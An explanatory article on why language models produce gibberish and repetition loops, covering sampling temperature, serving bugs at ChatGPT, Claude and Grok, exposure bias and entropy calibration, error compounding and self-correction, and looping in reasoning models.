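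The result weakens one argument for a phase transition, because power-law correlations at a temperature of 1 could instead reflect the nested structure of language. It does not refute the other evidence, such as the correlations that persist in repetitive text, and Kühn and Rosenow say that real models may still have a transition. Their language also lacks two possible sources of gibberish. It has only 16 symbols, so there is no long tail of unfitting tokens for a high temperature to bring in. Its next-token probabilities also remain exact after an unlikely token, whereas a trained network's predictions can get worse.

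In experiments on trained models, low temperatures consistently give repetitive text, high temperatures give incomprehensible text, and temperatures in between give readable text. The experiments do not agree on a critical temperature. They used different measures and different prompts, and most of the models were small and old.

Newer models differ widely in how well they tolerate high temperatures. La Rosa tested thirteen models without truncation, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points, while the other seven lost at most 10. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, only Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B had large losses, of 30 and 38 points.

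### ChatGPT, February 2024

Software faults can disturb the choice of tokens even at normal settings. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer ordinary requests with nonsense. PopSci's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes a reply containing the phrase "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth", which later changes to something like Spanish. One user wrote that they had not been doing anything different. A report in the AI Incident Database (2024) describes replies from the same incident that mixed Spanish and English, contained invented words, or repeated phrases over and over.

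OpenAI identified the problem within minutes of announcing an investigation and reported normal service about seven and a half hours after the announcement. Its *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the incident to an update meant to improve the user experience. The update introduced a bug in the step that picks the numbers standing for tokens. In some configurations of graphics chips, the small programs that carry out the model's calculations returned wrong results, and the model "chose slightly wrong numbers".

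Token numbers are only labels, so a slightly wrong number can produce an unrelated word. OpenAI does not explain whether the fault corrupted the probabilities or only the random selection of tokens. The reply that PopSci quotes still has the form of a polite question, so many of its tokens probably fitted the context.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in much more detail three faults that affected its Claude models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Anthropic describes the result only as degraded responses. The other two directly affected the choice of tokens.

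On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on some of its servers. A feature meant to speed up calculations then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Users who asked a question in English could find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

Truncation offers little protection against this kind of fault. Anthropic says it uses top-p sampling to avoid nonsense, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. That removes at most the least likely 1 per cent of the probability mass, so it keeps a token that has wrongly received a high probability.

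The third fault sometimes removed the most likely token. Claude's software spreads the calculation over many chips, and their rankings of the tokens have to match. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens highest, and the most likely token could disappear from the list. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024, when it happened occasionally at a temperature of 0, and added a workaround.

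In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and model settings. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It has since switched to an exact method.

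A fault that removes the most likely token does the most damage where the model is most certain, so it can spoil the easiest predictions in a familiar text. In the invented four-word example, removing "mat" after "The cat sat on the" still gives a good sentence most of the time, because "floor" and "couch" become more likely and "of" rises only to 3.5 per cent. But GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so removing "is" makes every other token 25 times as likely, including those that make no sense.

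The faults were hard to find because they overlapped in time and caused different symptoms on different platforms. The third also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's standard tests did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

### Grok, August 2026

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced the least coherent text of the three. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) dates the first reports to 19 August. A user who asked for a PDF received several paragraphs that began "match it without and your they and two for planets". Another reply, to the one-word prompt "balls", began "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". Both prompts are within the range a chatbot has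 learned to handle.

A statement on X called the output a "rare temporary generation glitch" and advised users to start a new chat or regenerate the answer. The American Bazaar attributes the statement to the company, but McKay (2026), in *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, attributes it to the Grok account and notes that a chatbot is a poor source on its own malfunctions. Some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page, while TechCrunch journalists could not reproduce the problem. No detailed explanation of the cause seems to have followed.

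The fragments contain many of the most common English words, such as "and", "to", "your" and "with". Text drawn according to plain word frequencies would look much like this, so the software may have lost or scrambled the context. A very high temperature tends to produce rarer words, because most of the vocabulary is rare. One of Nakaishi and colleagues' high-temperature samples reads "detached speeches tailor hello cellular networks early Symbol". But Phi's gibberish at temperature 2.8 also contained many common words, so their presence doesn't reliably distinguish faulty software from a high temperature. A few published fragments are not enough to identify the cause.

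### How to tell the causes apart

Word salad alone therefore doesn't show that a prompt was unfamiliar. A few checks can narrow down the cause, and the table lists the expected results of each.

| Check | Temperature too high | Software fault | Unfamiliar prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same prompt again | Different gibberish | Often a normal answer, if the fault comes and goes | Similar trouble |
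| Try a simple, common prompt | Gibberish | Gibberish, at least sometimes | Normal answer |
| Lower the temperature | Readable text | Gibberish may continue | Often readable, but perhaps wrong or repetitive |
| Look at the probabilities at a temperature of 1 | Mostly on fitting tokens | Different from those of a sound copy of the model | Spread out, or on unfitting tokens |

Running a prompt again is the easiest check. During Anthropic's third fault, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. But a second failure does not rule out a fault. Anthropic's system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so users who had reached a wrong server were likely to reach it again. Starting a new conversation helps, as does using the same model through another company. The two faults that affected Claude's choice of tokens occurred only on Anthropic's own service.

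Anyone who runs an open model can check for a software fault by changing the software. La Rosa did this with Llama 3.2 3B, whose score on GSM8K had dropped by 38 points at the higher temperature. In a different program, and with the numbers stored at higher precision, the score dropped by 40 points. The similar result makes a software fault unlikely and suggests that the model's own probabilities caused the drop.

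*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that models are more likely to generate text endlessly at a temperature of 0, especially when the context is long. This hardly ever happened with contexts of 32,000 tokens. With 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Next 80B did it in 4.8 per cent of cases at a temperature of 0, and GLM 4.6 did it 34 times as often at 0 as at 1. A repetition loop at a temperature of 0 is therefore no evidence that the prompt was unfamiliar. A temperature of 0 also doesn't avoid every software fault. In December 2024, Anthropic's software was dropping the most probable token at that setting.

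The most informative evidence, where the software makes it available, is the model's token probabilities before any temperature or truncation is applied. If fitting tokens are the most probable but the text is full of unfitting ones, the problem arose during sampling. If unfitting tokens are the most probable, the cause could be either the prompt or a fault in the calculation. Running the same context through a separate copy of the model can distinguish the two, because an unfamiliar prompt would produce nearly the same poor prediction in both copies.

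## How one bad word leads to more

A text can also go wrong when the prompt is ordinary and the software works. If the program happens to draw "of" after "The cat sat on the", the model must next continue "The cat sat on the of", which hardly anyone has written. The model learned little from its training about how to continue such text, so another unfitting word becomes more likely. *Derailment* is the point at which an unfitting token in the context makes the following predictions worse.

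### Trained on human text, used on its own

During training, a model predicts each token from the human-written tokens before it. A bad prediction raises the loss but never enters the context, so the next prediction still starts from what the human wrote. Engineers call this *teacher forcing*. When it generates text, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. *Exposure bias* is the harm that this mismatch may cause. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a widespread belief that errors therefore accumulate and distort a text more and more as it grows.

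One way to look for such accumulation is to compare the model's uncertainty about its own text with its loss on human text. A model is *entropy calibrated* if the two are equal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{Y} \sim \hat{p}}\left[-\ln \hat{p}(\hat{Y})\right] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^{*}}\left[-\ln \hat{p}(Y)\right]$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the model and $p^{*}$ is the true distribution of human text. The left side is the entropy of the texts $\hat{Y}$ that the model generates, and the right side is the model's log loss on texts $Y$ that people wrote. The loss per token stays roughly level from the start to the end of a human text, so a calibrated model's entropy per token should stay level too.

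Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that a model's uncertainty about the next token rises as it generates long text. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text (3.2 nats per token), but its effective number of choices was 61.2 over its own long texts (4.1 nats). The increase was smaller for another transformer, from 28.1 to 34.7.

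They also proved a limit on the drift. Suppose that the model's KL divergence from the true distribution is $\varepsilon$ per token on average. In a simplified form of the result, the entropy at token $t$ can differ from the log loss by as much as

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$$

The square root appears because small divergences add up to $\varepsilon t$ over $t$ tokens, and a quantity's average can differ between two distributions in proportion to the square root of their total divergence. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.11 nats at the first token, 1.0 at the hundredth and 3.2 at the thousandth.

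The full version of the limit is even looser because it includes a factor of roughly the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a text of 100 tokens, the limit is about 15 nats, which is higher than the entropy of a completely flat distribution, 10.8 nats. The theorem is therefore consistent with a very accurate model collapsing within a hundred tokens, but does not imply that it will.

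### Rare words as a cause

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang ask whether larger models trained on more data will solve the problem. They start with a toy model that only counts words. Its training text is $m$ words drawn from a power law, in which the $i$-th most common word has probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. Zipf's law is the case $\alpha = 1$, and a larger $\alpha$ means a lighter tail.

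To write, the toy model draws words at random from those it has seen. It behaves normally as long as it saw every word in the context at least twice in training. Once it draws a word that it saw only once, it derails, and its entropy is higher by a fixed amount $C$ for the rest of the text. If each draw has a probability $q$ of producing such a word, the average entropy at token $t$ is

$$H_t = H_0 + \left(1 - (1-q)^t\right) C \approx H_0 + q\,t\,C$$

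where $H_0$ is the normal entropy and the approximation holds while $qt$ is small. The average climbs steadily, although each single text is either sound or derailed.

More training data makes derailment rarer, at a rate that depends on the tail:

$$q \propto m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$ the exponent is −1/3, so 1,000 times more data reduces $q$ tenfold. With $\alpha = 1.1$ the exponent is −0.09, and the same increase cuts $q$ by only about half. The gain is small because a larger training text contains new rare words, which the model can then reproduce. Tokens that never occurred in training pose less risk here because a model almost never writes them.

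Cao and colleagues then tested real base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. Each model continued 5,000 each of Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems, for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on the human originals stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. The entropy of the generated text was much higher than this loss, and the gap widened as the text grew.

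To test whether the gap is smaller in larger models, they fitted an exponent for each kind of text. An exponent of −0.1 means that making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap by about 20 per cent, while −0.33 means that the gap shrinks by more than half.

| Text | Measured α | Exponent the toy model predicts | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
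| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Larger models drift almost as much as small ones when writing prose. At an exponent of −0.1, closing nine tenths of the gap would require increasing scale ten billion times. The gap shrinks faster with scale for code, as the toy model predicts.

The match is encouraging but doesn't establish that rare words are the cause. It rests on three datasets, two of which behave alike. The toy model's prediction is about the amount of training data, but the experiment compared models of different sizes, and the Pythia models all trained on the same text. A more direct test would check whether rare tokens tend to come just before entropy rises.

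The drift is visible in excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B's continuations of ordinary Wikipedia passages, generated without raising the temperature. Excerpts with an entropy below 1 nat per token were repetitive or copied from the training data, while those at about 2.5 nats read like an encyclopedia with some odd facts. At 5 nats, one excerpt listed "Kiwi tossed with autoimmune syrups and served on the rocks", and at 7.6 nats another consisted of symbols and scraps of web code.

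### Calibration without losing variety

Truncation, lower temperatures and instruction training usually reduce the entropy, but they also raise the log loss on human text, because the model gives less probability to some of what people write. Cao and colleagues call this a loss of diversity.

Braverman and colleagues had shown that the loss is avoidable in theory. Their method raises the probability of each whole text to a suitable power, then rescales the results to sum to one. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of just 20 tokens, so no computer could calculate that sum.

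Cao and colleagues proved that a much smaller calculation would be enough. It adjusts the probability of each candidate token $y$ according to where that token leads:

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto \hat{p}(y)^{1+\beta}\, e^{-\beta F(y)}$$

Here $F(y)$ is the *future entropy*, the total entropy of the rest of the text if the program picks $y$, and $\beta$ is a strength fitted separately for each position. After "The cat sat on the", the word "of" would get a high $F$ because the model would then spread its probability over many continuations. An unusual but fitting word such as "ottoman" would get an ordinary $F$ and so lose less probability. Truncation can't make this distinction because it removes words only for being unlikely.

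The proof assumes that someone can train predictors of future entropy that are accurate on new text. If so, the entropy comes close to the log loss, and the log loss does not rise. The procedure is still impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. Braverman and colleagues had also proposed a version that needs less computation because it looks only one word ahead. They report that calibration lowered the perplexity of one small recurrent model's output by about 20 points.

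### LeCun's argument and the reply

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, drew a far more sweeping conclusion from accumulating errors. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, half of all answers are wrong after 69 tokens and 87 per cent after 200. At 1,000 tokens, about one answer in 23,000 is still correct. On his slide, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

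The arithmetic is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. The slide, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, mentions one of them, that errors are independent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, adds that the error rate must be the same at every position and that the model must never recover from an error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that independence is implausible for a network whose predictions depend on its earlier output, and cites evidence that error rates can fall partway through a text. Versions of the argument still appear, as in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which measures the distance between an output and the reference answer in a way that rules out later tokens undoing an error.

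Miranda suggests replacing LeCun's formula with a chain of two states. In the good state, the text is on track, and each new token has a probability $e$ of moving it to the bad state. In the bad state, each new token has a probability $r$ of bringing it back. A text that starts on track is in the bad state after $n$ tokens with probability

$$b_n = \frac{e}{e+r}\left(1 - (1-e-r)^n\right)$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.5$, this almost immediately settles at $0.01/0.51$, or about 2 per cent. In the table, the error rate stays at 0.01 and the recovery rate varies.

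| Recovery rate | Bad at token 10 | Bad at token 100 | Bad at token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 0 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

LeCun's formula, which assumes no recovery, is the last row. Any recovery keeps the bad share below 100 per cent, however long the text, but the share can still be high if recovery is slow.

Recovery does not change the chance that a text contains no errors, which is still $0.99^n$. LeCun's formula therefore holds for tasks where one wrong token ruins the result, such as copying a long number, but not for an essay that is still acceptable with an awkward phrase, or a calculation in which the model corrects a mistake before giving its answer. With a recovery rate of 0.5, the thousandth token is on track 98% of the time.

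The toy model of rare words also assumes that a derailed text never recovers. If texts could recover, their average entropy would stop rising after roughly $1/(q+r)$ tokens. Cao and colleagues saw the gap widen over texts of up to 1,024 tokens, which suggests that base models sampled without truncation recover slowly, or that derailed text keeps getting worse. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to success rates at different lengths but has not yet reported results.

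### How well models recover

Tianxing He and colleagues tested whether a small transformer trained on Wikipedia could recover from its own errors. They gave it passages written either by people or by the model itself, then had it continue each one for 20 tokens. If errors accumulate, the human passages should lead to better continuations, and the advantage should grow with the length of the passage. But automatic quality scores differed by only about 1 per cent, with no clear increase for longer passages. Human judges rated the continuations from 0 to 5, giving an average of 3.61 after human passages of 60 tokens and 3.59 after the model's own.

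When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a human-written passage, the model's continuations were noticeably worse, but they improved as the model wrote more. Even after a long string of random words, the output had basic sentence structure.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They report that errors accumulate and make the text worse, and that perplexity does not reveal this. Length may explain part of the disagreement. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently derailing a text, about 6 per cent of texts will have derailed by token 60, and 63 per cent by token 1,000. An experiment with passages of 60 or 100 tokens could easily miss the accumulation.

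A model can also recover without changing a word of the text. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled parts of prompts and examined how models still produced correct outputs. In the early layers, the repair appeared at the damaged positions. Later layers gathered its effects at the undamaged positions and finally at the position where the model makes its prediction. This happened even in small transformers trained only on clean text, so a model can learn to do it without training on damaged text. In five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Garg and Beck could partly predict from the first layer's activity when the repair would fail.

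In commercial use, Anthropic has observed that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, but gives no rate. *Self-Correction Bench* measured recovery by placing errors in models' own output. It compares ordinary chat models with *reasoning models*, which developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives these accuracies:

| Model | Without reasoning | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
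|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |

Adding "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap. The models could evidently correct the mistakes but usually continued as if the text so far were right. "Wait" makes a correction the likely continuation.

Reasoning models do not always recover from unhelpful text in their own reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested this by inserting rambling, irrelevant or misleading passages. The models were good at identifying most such passages when asked, but often continued them when they were inserted. Larger models sometimes coped worse than smaller ones with short irrelevant passages.

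### Errors over long tasks

A model's past mistakes can raise its error rate on long tasks, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

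To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the model's earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors there were, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect at that point if the earlier answers were correct, but they too got worse when some were wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A likely reason is that models are trained to continue text, so they follow mistakes with more mistakes.

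Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the history helped models that answered directly. So in this task, the models avoided the damage mostly by not using the bad context.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, the largest models they tested managed no more than about six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. If any single error made the whole attempt fail, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. LeCun's formula also implies that small improvements in accuracy let models complete much longer tasks. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the length of task a model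 can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

Adding numbers is much simpler than the work people give to *agents*, systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. *ReflectPO* (2026) analyses runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two sets of agent tasks. Another language model judged each step and found errors in 79 per cent of the runs on one set and 96 per cent on the other. The agent later recovered from 19 per cent of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14 per cent of the runs that had any. These figures may not hold for the much stronger models in use today. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a way to predict whether an agent will recover from an error on its own, so that a person or another program can step in when it won't.

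An agent's errors can also stay hidden for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 1,794 annotated runs by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared only much later. The steps in between can be fluent and orderly, because each one builds sensibly on the earlier mistake.

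## Repeating and inventing: what models do when they run out of knowledge

A model that lacks the knowledge to continue a text often repeats something it has already written or makes something up. Neither kind of output looks random. In a repetition loop, the model gives nearly every token a probability close to 1, and fabrications read like ordinary prose even though they are false.

### Loops in GPT-2

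Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known early account of loops in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They prompted GPT-2 Large with a news story about unicorns in the Andes that spoke perfect English. When they used *beam search*, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one overall, the model wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they drew tokens at random without truncation, meaning that even unlikely tokens could be chosen, it wrote about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that speak a "paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing". The model and prompt were the same both times, so the method of choosing tokens determined which failure appeared.

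Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 ordinary web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Ended in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
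| Top-k at 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Random draws without truncation | 0.22% | 22.7 |

A perplexity of 1.5 corresponds to a loss of 0.4 nats per token, against 2.5 for the human text. The model therefore assigned far higher probability to the text from greedy decoding than to the human text. Holtzman and colleagues suspected that the gap is a property of language, because people avoid stating the obvious. They thought larger models alone were unlikely to solve the problem.

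Each time a phrase repeats in the context, the model also becomes more likely to repeat it again. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including ones they sampled at random. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes a similar test with the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place", in which the probabilities of the repeated tokens quickly levelled off near 1.

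Even with random draws, a model is unlikely to stop repeating a sentence after any given copy if each token is highly probable. If a sentence has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the chance of writing it once more is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent, and the text will contain about nine further copies on average. At 0.999 per token, the average rises to about 99.

Researchers disagree about where this tendency comes from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two accounts. The first is that it comes from the training text, since versions of GPT-2 trained on more repetitive text also wrote more repetitively. The second is that it comes from circuits inside the network, chiefly *induction heads*, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The accounts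 are compatible, because the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text also affects whether induction heads form.

### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved, then returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They generated 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. Developers had made several of the models by *distillation*, which means training a small "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher".

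| Model | Parameters | Answers that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 7 billion | 49% |
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, distilled from QwQ-32B | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, distilled from QwQ-32B | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

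A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. The gap between 30 and 4 per cent therefore suggests that the student failed to learn something.

Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 51 per cent of its answers to hard problems and 13 per cent of those to easy ones. The two Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating sentences about how to present it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." So a loop does not always mean the model has run out of knowledge.

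In one problem, twelve letters are paired at random, and each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word. The solver has to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The small OpenThinker3 model counted the possible pairings correctly. It then kept restating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order, at first with slightly different phrasing and later with identical phrasing.

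Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had each model continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. Raising the temperature to 1 increased the student's count only to eight, so the student could do little at that point except loop.

### A hard step next to an easy one

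Pipis and colleagues use an example to explain how a gap in learning turns into a loop. At one point in a solution, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and goes back over earlier steps with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn, but the right step is hard, and the student cannot tell it from four other candidates.

The student minimizes its log loss by spreading the 0.7 evenly over all five, which gives each a probability of 0.14. This even split is its default prediction for the hard step. Going back still has a probability of 0.3, which makes it the most likely single choice, so greedy decoding picks it. The text then returns to the same point, where the same probabilities lead to the same choice.

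In general, if the easy step has probability $p$ and the student confuses the right step with others so that there are $n$ candidates, greedy decoding goes back whenever

$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$, three candidates are enough. The next table applies different temperatures to the five-candidate example, assuming the student has the same probabilities each time it reaches this point.

| Temperature | Student goes back | Student takes the right step | Perfect learner takes the right step |
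|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |

A low temperature helps a model that has learned the right step, but keeps a model that has not learned it in a loop. Raising the temperature gets the student out of the loop only by making it try options at random. At any temperature, the right step has at most a one-in-six chance, because the student has six options and no information about which one is right.

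Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a small transformer that they trained on routes through artificial maps. On each map, five paths led away from a central point and one of them ended at the goal. At each step, the training routes moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

At a temperature of 0, many of the network's routes went back and forth between the start and the centre. Only 5.5 per cent reached the goal, compared with the 20 per cent expected from picking a path at random. On maps with shorter paths, where the network could learn which path was right, this looping almost disappeared.

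They also trained a version on routes that sometimes tried wrong paths before finding the right one. At a temperature of 1, it reached the goal 72 per cent of the time. Its routes averaged 67 steps, while a perfect learner's would average 25, so the missing knowledge still made its routes longer after the loops had gone.

### Returning to the same mistake

Some loops arise even when no step is especially hard. On another contest problem, the small OpenThinker3 model made an error, reached a contradiction and started again. It then repeated the same error and contradiction several times in a row.

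Pipis and colleagues imitated this with training routes in which one of the five paths was chosen at random, and each wrong choice led back to the start for another random choice. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2, but a real network makes small errors and might give one path 0.25. If these errors were independent from one visit to the next, the most likely path would keep changing and greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) would soon find the goal. Instead, the most likely path stayed the same on 80 per cent of consecutive visits, and with greedy decoding the network reached the goal in only 44 per cent of cases.

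The network's preference must come partly from its learned probabilities, and not only from copying its previous choice. Its second most likely choice also stayed the same on 60 per cent of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes the second choice and so left nothing in the text to copy.

A higher temperature works well here because the network's probabilities are already almost right. It raised the success rate to about 99 per cent, and at a temperature of 1 the routes were as short as a perfect learner's. When trained instead on routes that slightly favoured untried paths, the network reached the goal every time, even with greedy decoding.

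Pipis and colleagues also examined how repetition makes more repetition likely. They reused the maps with a hard step, but replaced one training route in a thousand with an endless loop. The network behaved normally at first, but once it had gone back a few times, the probability of going back again climbed towards 1. Without the looping routes, that probability stayed roughly constant. Plenty of web pages repeat a line many times, so a language model could easily learn the same behaviour.

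These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Pipis and colleagues retrained the small networks after a reader found a fault in the training code. The fault did not affect the tests on real reasoning models. Researchers do not know how closely the artificial maps match those models, because they cannot list every step a model might take in a real solution and measure its probability.

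### Uncertain before the loop, certain inside it

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long division, square roots to many digits, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. It distinguishes loops of digits from loops of statements.

| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of statements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 45% |
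| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 19% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 26% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning | 5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning | 4% | 0.3% |

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, but their results may well agree with those of Pipis and colleagues, because the loops in the contest problems were probably mostly of statements. In both model families in the table, loops of statements become rarer as the models grow, while loops of digits show no such trend.

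Base models and ordinary chat models rarely produced statement loops (below 3 per cent). Reasoning models learn to recheck their work with words such as "Wait" and "But", which make it easy to return to earlier steps. According to Duan and colleagues, statement loops typically start when the model can neither solve the problem nor stop. Words like "Wait" become frequent, and many different continuations could follow each one. At first the sentences repeat the same ideas in different wording. Then the wording repeats too, and the entropy drops almost to zero.

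Inside the loop, the next-token distribution would therefore show a very confident model, even though the model was uncertain earlier. In the two models that Duan and colleagues examined closely, internal activity during loops differed so much from normal activity that a simple classifier could tell them apart with at least 99 per cent accuracy. They also used a change in this activity to predict statement loops before the text began to repeat. More randomness reduced looping, but loops of digits persisted even at a temperature of 1.

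### Lists that the model cannot finish

Missing facts can make a model repeat itself, just as a missing step in a proof can. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 models on long lists, such as all 88 constellations or every episode of the television series *The Wire*, at a temperature of 0.7 with truncation. The smallest model, answering without written reasoning, looped in seven of eight attempts at the constellations. In one list, the first 47 entries were mostly right and the remaining 41 were all "Volans", a real constellation, though the numbering continued correctly to 88.

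None of the four Gemma models looped when asked to list the US states or the chemical elements, lists that appear all over the web. This fits the idea that models start looping when they run out of knowledge, though two lists are weak evidence.

A common remedy for repetition is a *repetition penalty*, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the text. It can make the output incoherent because good text also repeats words. At a strong setting, one Gemma model asked to write a computer program ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts, with steadily worse syntax. It replaced the real command "writeln!" with an invented one, "writable!", because it had already used the real one. A standard refusal turned into "I cannot help with thus".

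Lazaridis and colleagues instead changed a few of the network's internal components. Reversing the effect of a single neuron in the smallest model stopped all 13 loops on the prompts they had used to find that neuron, but on new prompts it only reduced loops from six to four. With the best set of changes for each of the four models, loops on new prompts fell from 46 to 12 across 384 answers.

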